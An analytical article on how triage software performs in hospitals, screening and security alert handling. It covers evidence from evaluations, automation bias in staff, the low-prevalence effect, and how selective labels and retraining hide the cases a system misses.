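The 2022 evaluation of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which flags possible sepsis, used an even weaker comparison. Among flagged patients, mortality was 18.7% lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses. Both groups had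 the software, so even if the estimate is right, it measures the benefit of answering an alert promptly.

### Emergency departments

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a nurse usually assigns each one a level of urgency, a step called triage. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a two-month study at seven hospitals by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. In nearly 50,000 visits, more than 500 nurses and a model each predicted at triage which patients the hospital would admit.

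According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8%. The reported accuracy figures imply a specificity of about 89% for the model, compared with 85.7% for the nurses, so the model also wrongly predicted admission for a smaller share of the patients who were not admitted. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

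This comparison is fairer than many because the nurses and the model assessed the same patients, and the hospitals knew each patient's outcome. But doctors decide whom to admit, so admission is not quite the same as serious illness. The model was also not yet guiding care, so the study could not show whether patients would benefit.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage, published between 2010 and 2025. Their main statistic, a pooled AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration in adults, comes from only four of those studies. The results of those four varied far more than chance would explain, and the reviewers expect a similar new study to report an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that compared an AI model directly with another method, the AI's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Ashour and El-Banna point out that a higher AUROC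 does not guarantee better decisions at the threshold a hospital uses.

They also projected that, at such a threshold, AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. That is between about one and ten extra false escalations for each miss avoided, depending on where in each range the true figures fall. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off. However, these projections rest on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold lies, and have not been observed in patients.

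*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a system in daily use. It reanalysed data on 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in one health system, which introduced an AI triage tool between May 2021 and April 2023. The data covered the 180 days before and after each launch. The tool estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the reasons for the recommendation and makes the final decision.

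After the tool's launch, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. The share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, while the number of patients in the two most urgent levels stayed at about 22,700. The tool therefore mainly moved patients out of the middle level and into faster treatment areas for minor problems. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

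Whether the change was safe depends on how many of the thousands of additional patients rated low-urgency were seriously ill. Levin and colleagues analyze speed and money, and cite an earlier study for patient outcomes. Their analysis excludes 3,925 visits (2.2%) in which patients left before staff decided what to do with them. Some of these patients may have given up after a long wait, so the analysis could omit some of the harm from a low priority. Some of the authors are employees of Danaher Diagnostics, a medical technology company.

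### How much longer do unflagged cases wait?

Moving one case forward in a queue moves others back. Suppose a radiologist has 30 scans waiting, each of which takes six minutes to read. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 87 minutes on average before its reading begins. If software moves five flagged scans to the front, they wait 12 minutes on average, while the other 25 wait 102. The total wait for the flagged scans falls by 375 minutes, and the total for the others rises by the same amount.

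If the queue contains five serious scans and the software flags four, those four are read 75 minutes sooner and the fifth is read 15 minutes later. The average wait for a serious scan falls, but the patient whose scan the software missed is worse off than if the hospital had never installed it.

The delay grows with the share of work that jumps ahead. In a standard queueing model, where cases arrive at random and flagged ones always go first, the average wait for unflagged cases rises by a factor of

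1 / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the share of the reader's total time that flagged cases take up. If *b* is 15%, unflagged cases wait 18% longer. If *b* is 50%, they wait twice as long. A hospital that lowers its threshold to avoid misses therefore also lengthens the wait for the serious cases it still misses. An evaluation of an AI-ordered worklist needs to report delays for both groups, because an average over all scans would hide the exchange.

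Software can shorten the wait for everyone only if it also reduces the work or speeds it up. In MASAI, it reduced the amount of reading. In the three emergency departments, the longest quarter of stays lasted at least 554 minutes before the launch and at least 496 minutes afterwards, so the improvement was not limited to short stays. This makes a large hidden delay less likely, although the figures do not separate patients by urgency.

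### When an irrelevant detail changes the order

A system that performs well on average can still treat particular patients badly. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. They used real emergency records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. Several language models then chose which patient in each pair staff should see first.

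Given neutral clinical information about two patients, the models picked the one who would deteriorate well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, testing 18 kinds of detail across 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The effect varied considerably between models.

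A lower priority for frequent visitors could be statistically reasonable if they deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. The effect of stigmatizing wording is harder to defend, because the choice of words adds little medical information. The researchers compared stigmatizing and neutral wordings of the same idea, such as "heavy user" and an established patient with several chronic conditions. The stigmatizing version caused more harmful switches every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

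Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change. However, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found bias by race and sex. It also found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning with missing data and unfamiliar patient groups. Biases evidently depend on the model and the test, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one system applies to its own.

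Jarrett's experiment used pairs of patients, not a full waiting room, and did not affect anyone's care. It also did not test nurses on the same pairs. Staff are known to take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously, so the software may be no worse than the people it would assist. But the software is easier to test, because researchers can change one phrase and run the same case again. A nurse would remember the patient.

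### Security alerts that nobody sees

The Sophos system closed 61% of alerts automatically, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. A false negative was an alert that the system would have closed but that deserved an investigation. To measure this rate, Turcotte and colleagues had the system hold back a sample of the alerts it was about to close and send them to analysts. The sample represented each category of alert equally, so that common types would not crowd out rare ones.

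The 1.36% appears to be a share of the alerts worth investigating, not of all closed alerts, because the paper uses the term that way in a test on public data. If so, the system's sensitivity is about 98.6%. In the six months of data behind the model, analysts put about 162,000 alerts into investigations. At the same error rate, the system would have wrongly closed roughly 2,200 more.

Turcotte and colleagues calculate that this comes to less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one does not necessarily hide the attack. In all but two cases over six months, the same event produced another alert that the system handled correctly.

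Few triage systems are checked this well, but the check compares the system only with the analysts' own judgement. If an analyst would have dismissed a real attack, closing the alert counts as correct. The two missed incidents were discovered only afterwards, and both resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. The paper also gives no margin of error for the 1.36% and does not explain how the researchers corrected for oversampling rare categories. It does not report whether analysts used the time they saved to find more attacks, though they did notify clients sooner.

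Less information is available about the threats that other security systems miss. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes an earlier commercial filter that removed 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of language-model agents on recorded investigations. The team had a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent that used the same tools. The paper gives a combined accuracy score but no separate figure for the real threats that the agents dismissed.

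### Who followed the unflagged cases, and for how long?

Only a few evaluations of systems in use directly counted harm to unflagged cases. MASAI followed women with clear results until their next screening. The trial in 74 hospital units and the study by Subbe and colleagues counted deaths among all patients. Sophos checked a sample of unflagged cases. The RWJBarnabas and TREWS results cover only patients the software had rated high-risk.

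Follow-up was also fairly short. The Sophos figures cover six months, the emergency department data 180 days after each launch, and the CONCERN protocol one year. In security, Ndichu and colleagues found that few of their 87 core studies tested systems in real operations, and they found comparatively little evidence that systems stay effective as conditions change.

A small yearly drop in sensitivity could cancel the benefit without showing up in studies of this length. If software starts with a sensitivity of 90% and loses two percentage points a year, its advantage over careful manual sorting with a sensitivity of 85% would be gone halfway through the third year. With 200 serious cases a month, the software would be missing just two more cases a month at the end of a six-month study than at launch.

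## How does a machine's ranking change human judgement?

Staff often see the software's score for a case before they have formed their own view, and the score can change what they conclude. Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to fail to act on a problem shown by other evidence because the software raised no alarm (an omission error).

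*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates the commission error with a 1992 flight simulation. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an omission error, for example, by letting the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, although the altimeter shows the drift.

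Triage mainly produces omission errors, because staff examine the flagged cases and usually discover the software's mistakes there, while nothing prompts them to look closely at the rest. A nurse who accepts a wrong low-risk label has technically followed bad advice, but the effect is much the same as getting no alert, because the advice was to do very little.

Jovchevski and colleagues attribute a miss to automation bias only if a person could reasonably have found and recognized the contrary evidence. No analyst has that chance when the Sophos system closes an alert automatically, and an analyst with two minutes per alert may not have it either. Automation bias matters most where people still look at cases that the software has rated low, as a radiologist does when reading a low-risk mammogram.

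### When the software stays silent

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges and tracking their position on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

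Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though their gauges and map contradicted them.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that it announced correctly. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on those events and lowered it by about 38 points on the events it missed. If students' behaviour stayed the same and the aid never gave wrong instructions, it would reduce overall accuracy once it missed more than about a quarter of events. That threshold is well above the aid's actual miss rate, but the calculation treats all events as equally important.

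Students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit may not behave like experienced professionals. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of people who read mammograms for a living. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the help of software that marked suspicious areas on each image. The researchers told them to look at the films before the software's output. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed. The results were so poor that the researchers then gave the same films to 19 other readers without the software.

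| What the software had done | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the films. Excluding six that experienced readers judged probably undetectable, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

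The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the first result. The readers with software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that general reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, subtracting it from the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves about 12 points attributable to the software's failure to mark them. This rough adjustment suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the raw gap.

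### Rare cases in a low-risk pile

Half of Alberdi's test cases were cancers, but serious cases are much rarer in real work. This creates a separate problem, because people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) states that people seem to require stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and that they give up sooner when a search finds nothing.

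People can be much more likely to miss rare items than common ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* discusses a hospital experiment and suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from cases chosen for the experiment.

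Triage makes serious cases even rarer among the unflagged cases. In the running example, serious cases make up 2% of all cases but only 0.22% of the unflagged ones. With the lower threshold considered earlier, that share falls to 0.125%. Improving the software therefore leaves fewer misses but probably makes each one harder for a person to find.

Staff who review a pile labelled "low risk" face both problems, because they know the software found nothing alarming in the current case and they probably found nothing in the last hundred. Asking them to be careful may not help much. Scientific American reports that people have little voluntary control over the low-prevalence effect. Letting them change their answers may prevent some misses. In some laboratory searches, people had noticed the target but answered too quickly, and they caught the mistake when they had a chance to correct it.

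The MASAI trial gives some reason for optimism, because sensitivity rose even though most mammograms went to a single reader. But that figure covers all the exams, so it doesn't show how well radiologists found cancers in exams the software had scored low.

### Professionals and wrong AI advice

The evidence that wrong advice misleads people extends beyond these two experiments. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total.

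Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI-generated risk categories for mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. More experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm. Both results are a concern for organizations that rely on senior staff to catch what triage software leaves out.

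In more recent experiments, AI errors also influenced experts, though to varying degrees. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on scans for brain aneurysms. False marks from the AI affected their diagnoses, but the most experienced radiologists remained the most accurate and consistent.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favor of the AI's. The change helped in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the 560 estimates, they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

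Most of these experiments gave people an explicit wrong answer, so they measure commission errors better than the effect of an AI failing to flag something. They also often included far more AI errors than a good system would make in practice. The 7% and the drop to 20% accuracy are therefore poor predictions of error rates in a working hospital.

Three of the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed found no general automation bias. In one, Selten and colleagues (2023) tested 124 police officers. In another, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to make employment decisions about teachers. Participants tended to follow advice that matched what they already believed and to doubt the rest. This is confirmation bias, but in triage it could have the same result as automation bias. A reviewer who expects a case to be harmless, as nearly all unflagged cases are, will readily accept a low score.

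### Why do people rely on the software?

Skitka and colleagues see automation bias as a way to save effort. Once an automated aid monitors the gauges, people watch them less. Lyell and colleagues (2017) found signs of this in 120 final-year medical students who used simulated prescribing software. When its advice was wrong, they made more errors than students without it, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

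Other evidence suggests that people can rely on a tool without trusting it much. Skitka's students believed that their aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes airline pilots in a simulator who received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

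Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more emphasis on workload. Complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for attention. They report that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also trace both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust, so their account combines workload and trust. However, later research found automation bias even in people who had only one task.

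Some experiments do suggest that people follow AI advice because they trust it. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had people judge a partner's past behaviour before playing a cooperation game with them. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Even in Skitka's experiment, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made. But in a study of 223 dermatologists, Küper and colleagues (2025) found that trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much people relied on AI, so most of the variation remained unexplained by trust.

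Jovchevski and colleagues argue that each explanation is right about some cases. In "weak" automation bias, people do not check evidence they could easily have consulted. In "strong" automation bias, they see the contrary evidence and follow the software anyway. Some of Alberdi's readers may have stopped searching early because a film had no marks, while others may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

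Much of this reliance is also arguably reasonable. In the running example, an analyst with a spare hour would expect to find about 80 times as many serious cases by examining flagged cases as by examining unflagged ones. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the absence of an alarm can be rational, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept deferring to a system that reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check.

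Jovchevski and colleagues still count Rosbach's 38 harmful changes as bias, because they judge trust by how well the system performs, regardless of the user's confidence. That standard is sensible for a long series of decisions but hard to apply to a single one. An unsure pathologist who changed an estimate could not have known whether the change would be among the 29 improvements or the 38 mistakes. The split is also close enough to even that chance could explain it. Jovchevski and colleagues give a more convincing example, in which a loan officer ignores a specific reason to doubt the software. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with too few gig-economy workers, yet follows its high-risk rating for an applicant with irregular but legitimate income.

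To rely on the software reasonably, staff also need to know how often it misses serious cases, but they are poorly placed to notice when that rate changes. Suppose the share of serious cases it flags falls from 90% to 78%, while it still flags 1,000 cases in total. The unflagged pile then contains 44 serious cases instead of 20, or one in about 205. Someone who examines 50 unflagged cases at random will probably find nothing serious either before or after the decline.

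Alberdi's readers had a much larger change to notice. The software had missed about 30% of the cancers in an earlier trial, but it missed two-thirds in the new test. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the proportion was the same as before. Five found the software's marks more useful than in the earlier trial, because fewer were distracting.

### How the remedy depends on the cause

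Skitka tested several ways to get people to check a machine's instructions rather than save effort by trusting them. The 144 students in the study worked alone or in pairs. Students who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training had no effect on omission errors, probably because the machine gave no instruction in those cases to remind students of what they had learned. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

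Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested measures that demand more of people, such as making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Deciding first is harder to arrange with triage software, which orders the queue before anyone sees a case. A hospital could hide the score on a small sample of cases and ask staff to judge them unaided.

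The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people checked an AI's recommendations of job candidates more thoroughly when told that the AI could be wrong, but not when their responsibility was stressed.

Explaining the software's reasoning, so that people can see when it is weak, is not a reliable remedy for excessive trust. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and sometimes reinforce misplaced trust. Complicated explanations add to people's workload, while very simple ones can be particularly misleading when the AI is wrong. The main exception is a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which suggests that explanations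 can reduce overreliance when they make a hard task easier to check. Explanations also help only if people read them, which they are unlikely to do for a case they don't think is worth opening.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to make people think before they defer to software. A "reflection machine" shows the user questions, such as whether another interpretation is possible. Spending one minute on this for each of the 9,000 unflagged cases would take 150 hours a month. A "defeater" displays a warning when the software may be unreliable for a particular case, for example because the patient differs from those in its training data. This suits triage better because it interrupts staff only occasionally. But it is another automated alarm, and staff could also learn to trust the software whenever no warning appears.

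If staff are relying on the software reasonably, retraining them could make matters worse by shifting their time from flagged cases to unflagged ones, where they will find very little. The organization would do better to measure how often the software misses serious cases, perhaps by planting test cases, and adjust the threshold or the staff's instructions accordingly. All three causes probably operate in most workplaces. An organization can get some idea of how much each contributes by recording whether staff opened the relevant evidence before accepting a low score. If they rarely did, despite having time, easier or compulsory checks are a sensible first step. If they looked and still deferred, the organization needs to know whether the software was reliable enough to justify deferring to it.

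### Ignoring alarms but trusting silence

The same person can have both alert fatigue, which looks like too little trust in software, and automation bias, which looks like too much. In the running example, dismissing a flagged case without looking is right 82% of the time, and assuming that an unflagged case is harmless is right 99.8% of the time. Everyday experience therefore reinforces both habits, even though the first could miss up to 180 serious cases a month and the second up to 20.

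Alberdi's mammography software was especially likely to lead readers to discount its marks but rely on their absence. In an earlier evaluation, it averaged about two marks per case, so most marks were false and readers had good reason to discount them. A film without marks was unusual and therefore more informative.

The earlier trial, with 50 readers, shows that this habit can also help. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman's films, their decisions tended to be closer to correct with the software than without it. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks may have reassured them. Relying on the absence of marks could spare healthy women unnecessary tests, but it could also lead readers to overlook cancers that the software had not marked.

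A hospital can't tell whether the absence of an alert reassures staff by measuring how often they respond to alerts. A nurse who ignores most sepsis alerts may still worry less about a patient who hasn't triggered one. To find out, the hospital would have to compare how staff judge the same unflagged cases with and without the software's output, as Alberdi and colleagues did.

Remedies for alert fatigue may also strengthen automation bias. Raising the alarm threshold, for example, gives staff better reason to answer alarms but leaves more of the serious cases unflagged. Romeo and Conti note that people often check a system less when they believe it is highly reliable. Staff who see fewer false alarms may therefore become more likely to assume that unflagged cases are not serious, even though the higher threshold makes that assumption less reliable.

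## Why do an organization's records hide what its triage system missed?

Most organizations don't know how often their software misses serious cases, because they find out how a case turned out only if someone examines it, and the software largely determines which cases people examine. If they knew, they could correct staff who trust the software too much.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

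*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

Child-welfare hotlines have the same problem. The hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives over 15,000 calls a year, and a call worker decides which ones a social worker should investigate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied 83,311 reports from 2010 to 2014. The county holds more than 800 pieces of information about each report, but it knows whether the child went into care within the next 730 days only for the calls it investigated. For the rest, the outcome is blank whether the child was safe or in danger.

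Let *X* be what an organization knows about a case when it arrives. Let *Y* be 1 if the case is serious and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if someone examines it and 0 if not. The records contain *X* and *D* for every case but *Y* only where *D* = 1. A model trained on these records estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance that a case is serious given *X* and that someone examined it, but triage requires P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance given *X* alone, whether or not anyone examines the case.

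Statisticians can often correct for this kind of gap, but the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of being examined. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this is rarely true when experts consistently dismiss certain cases. If staff examine only the cases flagged above a fixed threshold, those below it have no chance of being examined, and a model can only extrapolate to them from the cases above.

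Suppose staff examine every flagged case and no others. If *r* is the share of cases flagged, *p* the precision and *m* the share of unflagged cases that are serious, then

sensitivity = *pr* / (*pr* + *m*(1 − *r*)).

The organization can measure *p* and *r* every month but not *m*. In the running example, *p* is 18% and *r* is 10%. Without *m*, the records are consistent with any sensitivity from 2% to 100%, although common sense rules out the lowest values.

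Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution for bail decisions, called contraction. Some judges are more lenient than others, so their records include outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have kept in jail. Contraction uses these differences in leniency to compare a model with the judges. Triage software removes most such differences by applying one threshold to every case.

The gap also makes it hard to test a replacement, because the test data come from the system that people want to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). It may have legal consequences too, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures calculated only from observed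 outcomes may be too high, so a company acting in good faith could still document its system's accuracy incorrectly.

### A decline that looks like progress

Suppose that a year later the organization still receives 10,000 cases a month, 200 of them serious. The system now flags 600 cases, including 120 of the serious ones.

| | At the start | A year later | How a manager might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
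| Cases flagged and reviewed | 1,000 | 600 | Workload is down 40% |
| Serious cases confirmed | 180 | 120 | Serious cases are down by a third |
| False alarms | 820 | 480 | False alarms are down 41% |
| Precision | 18% | 20% | Alerts are more reliable |
| Reviews per serious case found | 5.6 | 5.0 | Staff are more efficient |
| Serious cases missed | 20 | 80 | Not on the dashboard |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | Not on the dashboard |

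The fall in confirmed cases might worry a careful manager, but it could also mean that there were fewer serious cases to find, perhaps because a hospital prevented more infections or a company improved its defences. If the true number of serious cases had fallen to 133 and sensitivity had stayed at 90%, the system would also have caught 120 and missed only 13, and every figure on the dashboard would be the same.

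The manager does have one clue, which is that the actual precision of 20% is too low for a stricter threshold alone to explain. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold that flagged only 400 cases still caught 140 serious ones, so the original system would have caught between 140 and 180 with 600 flags, a precision of 23% to 30%. But a real fall in the number of serious cases could also explain the lower precision. The manager would also need to have kept the results for different thresholds from a year earlier to make this comparison.

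Filling in the missing outcomes can make matters worse. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the common medical practice of assuming that patients without a test result are healthy. If the organization in the example counted every unexamined case as harmless, its dashboard would show 100% sensitivity both at the start (180 out of 180) and a year later (120 out of 120).

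### How retraining can make the problem worse

Organizations retrain models to keep up with changing conditions. But unless someone examines a sample of unflagged cases, the new training data contain outcomes only for cases the old model flagged. The 80 missed cases are either absent from the data or labeled "harmless".

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a toy example to show how much damage the first option can do. In triage terms, suppose every case is serious. One feature, *x*, equals −1 in 90% of cases and 1 in the other 10%. The model gives each case the score θ*x*, where θ is between 0 and an upper limit *B*, and flags the case if the score is at least 0. It also converts the score into a probability that the case is serious, 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)).

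Training chooses the θ that minimizes the average "log loss", a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. If the organization knew the outcome of every case, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This increases with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then gives every case a 50% probability and flags them all. The estimate is poor, but this simple model can't raise the probability for one group without lowering it for the other.

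Now suppose the model starts with θ = 0.1. Cases with *x* = −1 score −0.1, just below the threshold, so nobody examines them. All the recorded outcomes come from cases with *x* = 1, and all of those are serious. The average loss on these cases is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which decreases as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to its limit.

If *B* is 5, the retrained model gives the flagged cases a 99.3% probability of being serious and the others 0.7%. Its precision is 100% and its sensitivity is 10%. Its loss is 0.007 on the recorded outcomes, which is almost perfect, but 4.5 over all cases. Giving every case a 50% probability would be far better, with a loss of 0.69.

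After retraining, the model flags the same cases as before but assigns a much lower probability to the rest. Before retraining, that probability was 47.5%, and a slightly lower threshold would have flagged those cases too. Now the threshold would have to fall almost to zero to flag them.

The example is deliberately extreme. With complete data, a model with one more adjustable number could have learned that every case was serious. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, in which a lender learned about repayment only from applicants it accepted. Over 400 rounds, a model retrained on accepted applicants stayed further from the ideal result than one that assumed a plausible worst case for rejected applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped, because those data also came only from accepted applicants.

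The worst-case method needs an estimate of how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, which data on accepted applicants alone can't provide. In one test, the researchers estimated it from a few applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

Labelling unexamined cases "harmless" causes a different error. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, regardless of who is ill. If untested people are counted as healthy, the records will show illness in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second. A model trained on these records will rate people in the second group as half as likely to be ill, and doctors who follow it may test that group even less. Chang and Wiens give the example of women, whom doctors test too rarely for heart disease. Their remedy replaces the missing results with estimates, but it can't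 work for kinds of patients whom nobody tests.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how a small difference can grow over many rounds. It models software that predicts where crime will happen, sends patrols there and learns from what they find. The model is an urn with red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

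If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on luck. When the model starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the second neighbourhood, although only 52% of the crime happens there.

"Eventually" could mean a very long time. On an average path from an equal start, the second neighbourhood's stock of balls would have to grow about 2,000-fold before it received twice as many patrols as the first. Early luck would probably matter much sooner. But triage software could go wrong faster than the urn, because reviewers never see the cases below its threshold.

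### When a correct alert looks like a false alarm

Missing outcomes can make a system look better than it is, but successful treatment can have the opposite effect. Suppose a hospital's system flags 1,000 patients, and 180 of them would deteriorate without help. If staff prevent half of those deteriorations, the hospital records only 90, and the system's precision appears to be 9% instead of 18%.

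Now suppose staff start to ignore half the alerts at random. They prevent 45 deteriorations instead of 90, so the hospital records 135, and the model's apparent precision on the dashboard rises to 13.5% even though care has gotten worse.

Retraining then teaches the model that patients with these warning signs usually do well. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warned that doctors who act on an imperfect model change the data that later models learn from. Three years later, researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated the effect. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes such models as potential "victims of their own success". According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, retraining can help at first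 by adapting a model to new conditions, but it can also cause further decline. The damage can also spread between models, because preventing sepsis prevents deaths, and a later model that predicts death would then learn from distorted data.

Child-welfare agencies may face a similar problem. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) note that a social worker's visit may reduce the danger to a child. If the child then stays safely at home, the agency's records look the same as if there had been no danger.

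Security teams probably have less trouble with this, because an analyst who finds an intruder confirms the alert before stopping the attack. The distortion matters most when an alert predicts harm that hasn't happened yet. A hospital can reduce the confusion by recording when an alert led staff to treat a patient, but it still won't know which of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

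### Models that learn what staff already suspect

A hospital may also credit its software with finding patients whom doctors had already found. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model for this problem, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The study took the highest score the model had given during each stay up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

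| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
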